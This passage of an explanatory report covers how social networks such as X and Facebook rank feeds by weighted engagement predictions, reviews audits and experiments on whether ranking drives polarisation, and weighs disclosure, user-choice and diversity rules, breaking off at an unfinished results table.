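# Regulating recommender algorithms on large social networks: disclosure, user choice and diversity rules

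## How a social network ranks a feed, and the rules proposed for it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts a user sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all use one because they have far more material than any user could view. Most of these systems use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts mainly by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Critics blame this method for deepening political polarisation, and governments and scholars have responded by proposing rules on disclosure, user choice and diversity of content. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), a project summary on the OECD's AI policy site, compares a recommender system to a personalised newspaper editor who chooses what to show each reader and what to withhold.

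The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Companies have larger goals, such as advertising revenue and keeping users over the long term, but nobody can measure how a single post affects them. Likes and clicks arrive at once, and the company gets some such signal for every post it shows. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those numbers represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

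### From millions of posts to one feed

A network cannot run its best prediction model on every available post each time someone opens the app, so a simpler program first gathers a pool of candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the 2023 version of X's "For You" feed from code the company published. In that version, the pool held about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers, and a simple statistical model then thinned them out. X's newer system, documented in X (2026), finds posts by strangers by converting the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and fetching the posts whose numbers lie closest to the user's. Gathering candidates can be crude because it only has to pick posts, but it limits the later ranking, which cannot promote a post that never entered the pool.

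Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in various ways. X's documentation lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, following the author, muting the author and reporting the post. The model learns to make these estimates from past behaviour. In Narayanan's simplified account, the system finds people who resemble the user and checks how they reacted to similar posts. Resemblance can be based on the accounts people follow or on traits such as age and language, but behaviour matters most because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos watched or skipped.

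Profiling is the use of data about a person's behaviour or traits to predict what that person will respond to. A law that forbids a network to ask for a user's race or gender may achieve little, because a model can pick up the same patterns from viewing history alone. The predictions are also rather inaccurate for any one person. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are much better at finding posts that will catch on with many people or with a particular niche.

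The network then combines the predictions into a single score for each post:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

A post's score is S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will react in way k and wₖ is the number of points the company gives to that reaction. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top of the feed.

Suppose post A is a holiday photograph that many people like but few reply to, and post B is a jab at a politician that gets fewer likes but more replies. Which post ranks higher depends on how much weight the ranking system gives to likes and replies.

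| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like is worth 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

The jab scores much higher than the photograph with the first pair of weights and lower with the second, although the posts and the forecast of what the user will do are the same in both cases. The two scores are equal (0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.05w) when w = 1.5, so the jab ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than one and a half likes.

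Real weights are well past that point. In 2023 X gave a predicted reply 13.5 points and a predicted like 0.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. By August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5, or ten likes. That cut of almost two thirds would not have changed the order of the two invented posts, so readers can't tell much from a headline about a platform "downgrading" a reaction until someone works out which posts change places. Li and Gao distinguish predicting how users will react, which is forecasting that a company can do well or badly, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth.

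Weights can also be negative. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report on X's August release, gives −43.2 for a tap on "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post. X's developers added a note the next day explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for a particular viewer, not counts of likes or reports. Some readers had wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the report term cancels less than half of what the like term adds for an average post.

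Because the ranking score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, one kind of reaction can substitute for another at a fixed rate. A post that nobody is likely to answer can therefore still reach the top on likes and reposts. Li and Gao call this property engagement fungibility. In their simulation of X's 2023 system, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts that link to unreliable sources and posts that link to reliable ones, and sometimes widened it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow the gap. This result concerns misinformation and comes from a simulation, but it is relevant to proposals to regulate the weights.

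The ranking system applies filters and spacing rules last, although X runs some filters before scoring to save computation. The early filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A later check removes spam and violent material. Spacing rules are needed because a feed in strict score order would fill up with one or two favourite authors. X's model scores each post without regard to the other candidates, so a separate step afterwards has to add variety. According to Antipov, the August 2026 settings multiply the score of each further post by the same author by a shrinking number, down to a minimum of 0.25, and multiply the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Another program then moves similar posts apart. Twitter's 2023 system simply removed consecutive posts by one author, according to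 *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023).

Networks therefore already give up some predicted engagement to add variety and keep the feed pleasant. But a feed with many authors can still lack variety in political viewpoints, because the authors may all hold the same opinion.

### From newest-first to ranked

Many early platforms showed posts newest first (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025, *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*). A strictly chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, newest first. It is one kind of non-profiled feed, which is any feed ordered without profiling, including one ranked by general popularity. By 2010 Facebook was moving away from strict chronological order with a formula called EdgeRank, which multiplied the user's closeness to the poster by a hand-set weight for the type of post and lowered the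 score as the post aged. Machine learning later replaced EdgeRank. YouTube switched from predicted clicks to predicted watch time in 2012, after ranking by clicks had led to widespread misleading thumbnails. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and Instagram did the same at around that time, reporting that its users had been missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. ByteDance also launched TikTok in 2016, building it mainly around recommendations and giving followed accounts a minor role. Older networks have since moved in the same direction.

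Facebook's next change shows how hard it is to control the effects of weights. In 2018 the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions" to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands. Documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen show that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change backfired too, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. He says nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents.

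### From ranking to polarisation

Political scientists distinguish affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political side, from ideological polarisation, which is the distance between people's positions on policy. Researchers often measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 and taking the gap, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 scores 55. People who would set nearly the same tax rate may still detest each other's parties, so a study that finds no change in policy views does not show whether the feed made people angrier at each other.

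The argument for regulating ranking on these grounds rests on four linked claims: ranking rewards engagement, divisive posts draw engagement, users therefore see more divisive posts, and seeing them makes users dislike the other side more or move further from it on policy. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

The claim that ranking rewards engagement is the best documented of the four, since companies describe it themselves. The negative weights complicate it a little. A post that enrages half its audience may also raise the predicted chance of a block or a "not interested" tap, and each of those lowers the post's score far more per unit of probability than a like raises it. Determining whether a given insult raises or lowers the score on balance takes data as well as the formula.

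The claim that divisive posts draw engagement is plausible and has some testimony behind it. Narayanan cites a former social media producer at Fox News who said the team deliberately posted divisive material to collect comments. But people disagree about what a reply signifies. Li and Gao class replies and quote-posts as slow, effortful reactions, and likes and reposts as reflexive ones. Among posts with equal total engagement in their collection from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. Both views may be right, because an accurate report can start a furious argument. A legislator who wants networks to favour "thoughtful" reactions would still have to decide whether a reply is thoughtful or quarrelsome, and the probability of a reply does not distinguish the two.

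The effect of a post's position in the feed is easier to test. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from the site's popular feed and asked them to pick up to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions to isolate the effect of rank. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%, and few participants named position as a reason for their choices. Rank had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. Ranking therefore affects attention even in a list of ten static posts, and real feeds are far longer. The null result on perceptions is a reason not to assume that drawing attention to a post also changes beliefs, although the study did not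 measure political attitudes.

The serious dispute is over whether ranking changes attitudes. Withrow and Weissmann, who write for the R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, cite experiments in which changing or leaving the feed did little to reduce polarisation. They suspect that television, newspapers and political elites contribute more to it. But experiments on individual users don't capture how posters adapt to what gets attention. Narayanan points to research finding that American politicians grew less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts attracted more attention. If ranking changes what politicians and publishers write, it changes what everyone reads, including the people in an experiment's control group, so a comparison between the two groups would miss that part of the effect.

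### The three kinds of rule

Disclosure rules require a network to publish how its ranking works, or to let outsiders test it. User-choice rules require it to offer an alternative to its own engagement-based ranking. This can be a chronological or other non-profiled feed, or third-party curation, in which the user picks an outside service to rank or filter the feed. Diversity rules push the network to favour varied sources and viewpoints, or long-form content, over the content that would rank highest on engagement alone.

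Disclosure, user choice and diversity rules act at different points in the chain from ranking to its effects on users. Disclosure changes nothing by itself, but its supporters expect regulators, researchers and users to act on the information. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* makes a modest case for it, arguing that the public knows very little about what recommender systems do to their users and that the best methods for finding out are the ones companies already use internally. A choice of feed removes engagement-based ranking only for the people who switch, so the number who switch matters as much as the effect on each of them. Diversity rules have the widest reach because they change what people see whether or not they ask for it, but they also bring the state closest to deciding what citizens read.

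Not all American bills fit this scheme. Withrow and Weissmann sort them into rules on platform design, transparency mandates and liability for what an algorithm delivers. Under liability rules, a company chooses its own ranking method but can be sued for the results. California's legislature passed a liability bill, SB 771, which would have let people sue when a platform's algorithm delivered content that violated the state's civil rights laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

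## Does engagement ranking polarise? Tests that turn it on or off

To test whether ranked feeds show people more divisive posts, researchers run audits that compare the posts a ranked feed picks for someone with those the same person would have seen in chronological order. To test whether seeing divisive posts changes attitudes, they run experiments that move people from one kind of feed to the other and survey them weeks later. Audits of Twitter have found that ranking favours divisive posts. The experiments have found no effect on dislike of the other side, although one, on X, found a shift in policy views.

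### What ranked feeds show

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The 806 American participants each installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated both sets in shuffled order. For each political tweet, they judged how far left or right it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether reading it made them feel better or worse about each side.

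The researchers report their results in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one score and the average of all the scores. Dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation gives an effect size, which readers can compare across questions that use different scales:

effect size = (average in group A − average in group B) / standard deviation

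If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 moves them to about the 69th. If the gap between people's 0–100 ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.1 would change that gap by 3 points.

Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 for all tweets and 0.75 for political ones. Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and the results were similar. Each participant rated both feeds, so differences between people cannot explain the result, and the finding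 that Twitter's ranking selected more divisive posts looks solid for that time. The finding about feelings is weaker, because participants answered straight after each tweet and their irritation may not last.

The audit also tested the companies' usual defence that a ranked feed gives people what they want. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see more like it. They rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (by 0.06), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). The researchers then built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted, which was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who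 object to anger in their feeds may therefore object mainly to anger at their own side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% in a national survey. The audit also covered only one moment. Over the years, ranking changes whom people follow and what authors write, so the chronological feed used as the baseline already reflects some of ranking's influence.

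Earlier audits differ on which political side gains from ranking. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár and colleagues, 2022) found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that ranking showed left-leaning users more from like-minded accounts. For its 51 far-left participants, ranking raised the visibility of far-left accounts they followed by about 22%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. The findings are compatible because a ranking system can show most people more of their own side and still favour one side overall.

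Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, audited X by comparing the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch between the two to tensions within engagement. If that is right, better prediction of clicks and replies would not bring the feed closer to what people say they value.

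None of these audits followed a feed as it reacted to its own users. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, did this with a small news site built for the purpose. Each visitor saw a ranked list of articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, which stood in for a like or a share. The site gave each article a popularity score, which decided its place in the list for the next visitor:

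- A plain click added 1 point.
- A click followed by a highlight added 1 + η points, where η is the reward for active engagement.
- In the lists shown to other political camps, the site multiplied the same points by 1 − λ, where λ is the degree of personalisation.

In the most extreme setting the researchers considered, one highlighted click counted as much as 101 plain clicks, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each had a list that ignored the others' choices. People with extreme views highlight more often, so the articles they chose rose quickly. More moderate readers in the same camp then clicked on those articles, partly because people click on whatever is at the top. In experiments with hundreds of participants, a site that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement led people to read more extreme articles than a neutral site did, and it widened the gap between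 what left-wing and right-wing readers read. These experiments changed both features together, so only the simulations separate their effects.

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people read, not their opinions. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems and polarisation, finds the same gap across the wider field. Studies of redesigned recommenders mostly report changes in what people see, and there is less evidence that polarisation falls as a result.

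### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of attitudes, which took place during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed and left the rest with the ranked one. The Facebook part involved about 23,000 people.

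The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms and how actively they used them. On Facebook, people saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, which fits the Twitter audit. But on both platforms they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Ranking can thus promote hostile posts while holding back unreliable ones.

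After three months, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on policy issues, political knowledge or other main attitudes. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect, is below 0.05. A null result from a trial of this size is good evidence against a large effect of switching ranking off for three months, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

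AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* argues that nobody should have expected people to report changed attitudes after so short a period. The objection is reasonable for feelings about political parties, which build up over many years. It doesn't hold for all short survey studies, because the experiment on X also surveyed people and found changes in some political views after seven weeks.

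### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

A more serious objection is that Meta altered the control group's ranked feed during the trial. Around the election it made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021.

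The emergency measures may have made the ranked feed look better in the trial's finding on untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59. If the measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the trial, it would have been about 78 without them, which is 22% lower than the chronological figure instead of 41%. This estimate is rough, because the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November and so covered about seven of the trial's thirteen weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

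Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat does not cover a control feed that changed partway through the trial. *Science*, which had published the trial, ran an editorial alongside the critics' letter. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted a more prominent caveat than a letter would provide. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* extends the complaint to the other papers from the collaboration with Meta, none of which explicitly mentioned the measures.

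The objection is weaker against the polarisation result, because Bagchi and colleagues measured views of news articles and nobody has shown that the emergency measures changed attitudes. Still, the trial compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily calmed, so it may have understated the effect of leaving the ordinary ranked feed. Outsiders cannot estimate by how much, because the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are not public. The trial is best read as evidence about Facebook's feed in late 2020.

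### Turning ranking on and off on X

Gauthier and colleagues avoided depending on X by using a setting it already offered. In 2023 users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov that summer, randomly assigned each to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

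Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. The first covered the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and compared those who switched to ranking with those who stayed. The second covered the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed and compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The Facebook and Instagram trial had tested only the move away from ranking.

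The main estimates are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed the researchers assigned to them, whether or not they stuck to it. Comparing only those who complied would undo the randomisation, since they may differ from those who didn't. But an intention-to-treat estimate usually understates the effect of actually using the feed. Here about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers report that estimates adjusted for compliance were very similar.

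The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets. For political views, positive numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.014) | −0.06 (0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.016) | 0.04 (0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.026) | 0.00 (0.992) |
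| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.007) | 0.01 (0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.004) | 0.02 (0.453) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (0.824) | 0.00 (0.883) |

Switching ranking on moved people's views to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching ranking off did not move views back. The group in this test was three times as large, so the null result does not come from a shortage of participants. The reported estimate and p-value for the combined index imply a margin of error of roughly 0.04, which excludes a reversal of anything like 0.12.

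#### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that ranking leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following afterwards. The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, ranked and chronological. Posts that an AI classifier labelled conservative made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the liberal share hardly differed (33.0% and 32.0%). Political activists supplied 27.3% of the ranked posts and 21.5% of the chronological ones. News organisations supplied 11.3% of the ranked posts and 26.7% of the chronological ones.

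People who moved to the ranked feed then began to follow more of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also followed more activists, and that increase came entirely from conservative activists. After seven weeks of ranking, their chronological tab would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the tabs of people who had never switched. Someone who turns off the ranked feed after using it for years would still see posts from accounts it introduced.

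This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where users had seen ranked feeds for years before the trial began. Gauthier and colleagues apply the same reasoning to experiments in which people left a platform. In one such experiment, in 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. Deactivation removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, but also everything else people do on the site.

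The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The researchers did not switch ranking on for a group, switch it off again and then survey them a third time. The data on followed accounts cover 2,387 people who shared their X usernames, only 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed. Following new accounts plausibly changed people's views, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

#### How far to trust the rightward shift

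People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, because X puts everyone on the ranked feed by default. They were somewhat older, more often white and more educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on these traits, and the results held. They acknowledge that reweighting can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who seek out a chronological feed might react unusually strongly to losing it, which could explain part of the difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off.

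Several of the p-values are close to 0.02, which is not strong evidence when researchers test many outcomes. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one test in fifty, so a study that tests more outcomes is more likely to find one by chance. For this reason the researchers combined all the policy and news questions into one index, which has a p-value of 0.004. Multiplying that by seven, the number of outcomes they report for the switch to ranking, is a crude and strict correction that gives about 0.03. The combined result is still significant at the 5% level after this correction, but the separate results for policy priorities and for Trump would not be. The combined result is therefore stronger evidence than the result for any single topic.

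An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small for one person, equivalent to moving from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of conservatism on these questions. It is unknown whether the effect would grow, level off or fade over several years. Participants used X at least several times a month, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on occasional users.

The reason for the rightward shift is also open to dispute. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi instead argues that the system amplified whatever drew the most engagement. He says this was conservative content in the United States in 2023, but the system could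 favour other politics elsewhere. Huszár and colleagues' finding gives his view some support, since Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. But X's ranking system had changed since then, and a comparison of two feeds cannot separate the effects of the owner's choices from those of users' tastes.

Engagement ranking may still have increased ideological polarisation, even though affective polarisation did not change. Policy views shifted right mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, which would widen the gap between the parties. The sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably, so a larger trial would have to confirm this.

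In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's affective polarisation over a short period by moving posts expressing partisan hostility up or down within X's ranked feed. Such posts are only part of the difference between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which may be why swapping one whole feed for the other had no visible effect on party ratings.

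### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

The worry about YouTube is slightly different: that its recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. Milli and colleagues note that later research found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests they were looking for such material. Gauthier and colleagues also list YouTube among the services where earlier studies found little evidence that algorithms limit users to views like their own.

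In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used naturalistic experiments to test how YouTube recommendations affect opinions. Short exposure to a recommender that keeps people among like-minded videos had limited polarising effects. This weakens the claim that a few evenings of one-sided suggestions radicalise ordinary viewers. It provides little evidence about the effects of years of viewing, or about the few people who seek out extreme channels. It also does not contradict the X experiment, in which participants used a ranked feed for seven weeks and could build up a list of followed accounts.

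### What trials of individual users miss

None of these experiments captures how ranking changes what politicians and publishers post, since the treatment and control groups both see the changed posts. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, but suit societal polarisation badly because it emerges from many people influencing one another. The argument is sound. It means that a null result for individuals cannot settle what would happen if a whole network changed its feed, but it does not show that the missing effect is large.

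Nobody has tested a chronological feed on every user at once, but researchers have simulated it. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the simulated runs. The debate as a whole consistently became less segregated into separate camps. The authors contrast this with the X experiment, which measured individuals and found no change in affective polarisation. Their result depends on the model's assumptions about how people react to what they see, and a less segregated debate may still be hostile.

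On Twitter and X, tests that turn ranking on or off give the best support for the first three of the four claims behind the case for regulation, which are that ranking rewards engagement, that divisive posts attract it, and that users therefore see more of them. On Facebook the evidence is mixed, since ranking increased uncivil content but reduced political and untrustworthy content. The fourth claim, that seeing such posts changes attitudes, holds only in part. Seven weeks of ranking on X shifted policy views slightly to the right among people who had been avoiding it, but no on/off trial changed how much people disliked the other side. A legislator can therefore argue that ranked feeds show people more hostile posts, but these trials do not show that switching ranking off makes people less hostile. The X result also suggests that an opt-out would do less for long-standing users than for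 new ones, because long-standing users already follow many accounts that the ranking system suggested.

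## Does a different ranking reduce polarisation? Tests that reorder the feed

Experiments that keep the ranked feed but change what it favours come closer to testing a diversity rule than those that switch to a chronological feed, which changes almost everything a person sees. Researchers have shown people less from their own political side, removed reshared posts, ranked hostile political posts lower, and added news or constructive posts. Two large Facebook trials in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes. Two later experiments using browser extensions found small reductions in affective polarisation.

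### Fewer like-minded sources and no reshares

The academics who tested chronological feeds with Meta during the 2020 US election also ran two trials that altered Facebook's ranked feed. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons and could not censor the findings.

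One trial addressed the worry that people are in "echo chambers", where they mostly see their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how much of their feed adult Facebook users in the United States got from like-minded sources. The median user got 50.4% from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the opposite side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

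The researchers also reduced like-minded content for about half of 23,377 consenting users, over the same three months as the chronological-feed trial. Meta's software predicted each user's political leaning and scored each Page or group by the predicted leanings of its followers or members. The feed demoted everything from the user's own side, including non-political posts. On a typical day, 92 of the 255 posts a treated user saw came from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group. Neutral sources filled more of the gap than opposing ones, whose share rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

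Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and extreme policy views. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also found no effects within the subgroups they tested, such as strong conservatives or people with low digital literacy. Users who were shown fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they still saw, so some of their demand for agreeable content remained.

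The other trial, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), removed every reshared post from the feeds of a random group of users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. Their polarisation did not change significantly, but they knew less about the news. Guess told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so reshares leave people better informed on balance. A rule against viral sharing could therefore leave users less informed without reducing polarisation.

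Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations for their null result. Politics is a small part of Facebook, Facebook is a small part of most people's information, and minds are hard to change during a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might have polarised people more than reducing it depolarised them. Meta's temporary election measures may have muted the results in this study too.

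Another possibility is that hostile posts make people dislike the other side, and the like-minded-source trial barely reduced them. The trial changed who people heard from much more than the tone of what they read. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views, about one fewer a day.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested the effect of hostile posts directly. They had no access to X's ranking system, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranges the feed after X has ranked it:

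1. The user opens the "For You" feed in Chrome or Edge, and X sends its ranked posts to the browser as usual.
2. The extension intercepts the posts before they appear on the page and sends them to the researchers' server.
3. The server picks out the political posts. A large language model gives each one a point for every attitude it expresses from a list of eight, which includes hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.
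4. The server treats a post with at least four points as hostile, moves it and returns the new order to the browser. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens.

The method works in a desktop browser but not in the phone app, and it can only rearrange posts that X has already sent. To increase the number of hostile posts some people saw, the researchers had to use posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that matched the user's own politics.

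The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the researchers demoted hostile posts for one group and added them for another for a week. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were not reordered. Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to them by 91%, and adding them raised it by 23%.

The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 0–100 scale than their control group did. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their own control group did. The uncertainty ranges are 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so each effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Chance is a less likely explanation because reducing and increasing exposure moved ratings in opposite directions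 by similar amounts. The 23% increase in exposure had about as large an effect as the 91% cut, which fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding polarising content does more than removing it, but the ranges are too wide to confirm this.

Three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience, so few of them can have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not survey participants again, so nobody knows how long the change in party ratings lasted. The study also excluded people if less than 5% of the posts in their feeds were political, which ruled out about a quarter of those screened.

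Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. But the repost rate was 0.46% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in their control group, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest drop in engagement. Political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile posts drew no more than other political posts. X's ranking could therefore promote hostile posts just by promoting political ones.

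### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, expanded the browser-extension method to Facebook, X and Reddit and ran it for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. Three came from a competition among researchers. The organisers chose the other two, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded and which use its software for classifying comments. The extension could add and delete posts as well as reorder them.

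The table gives effects relative to the control group. Negative numbers for polarisation mean less polarisation, and negative numbers for experience mean users reported fewer good experiences or more bad ones. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
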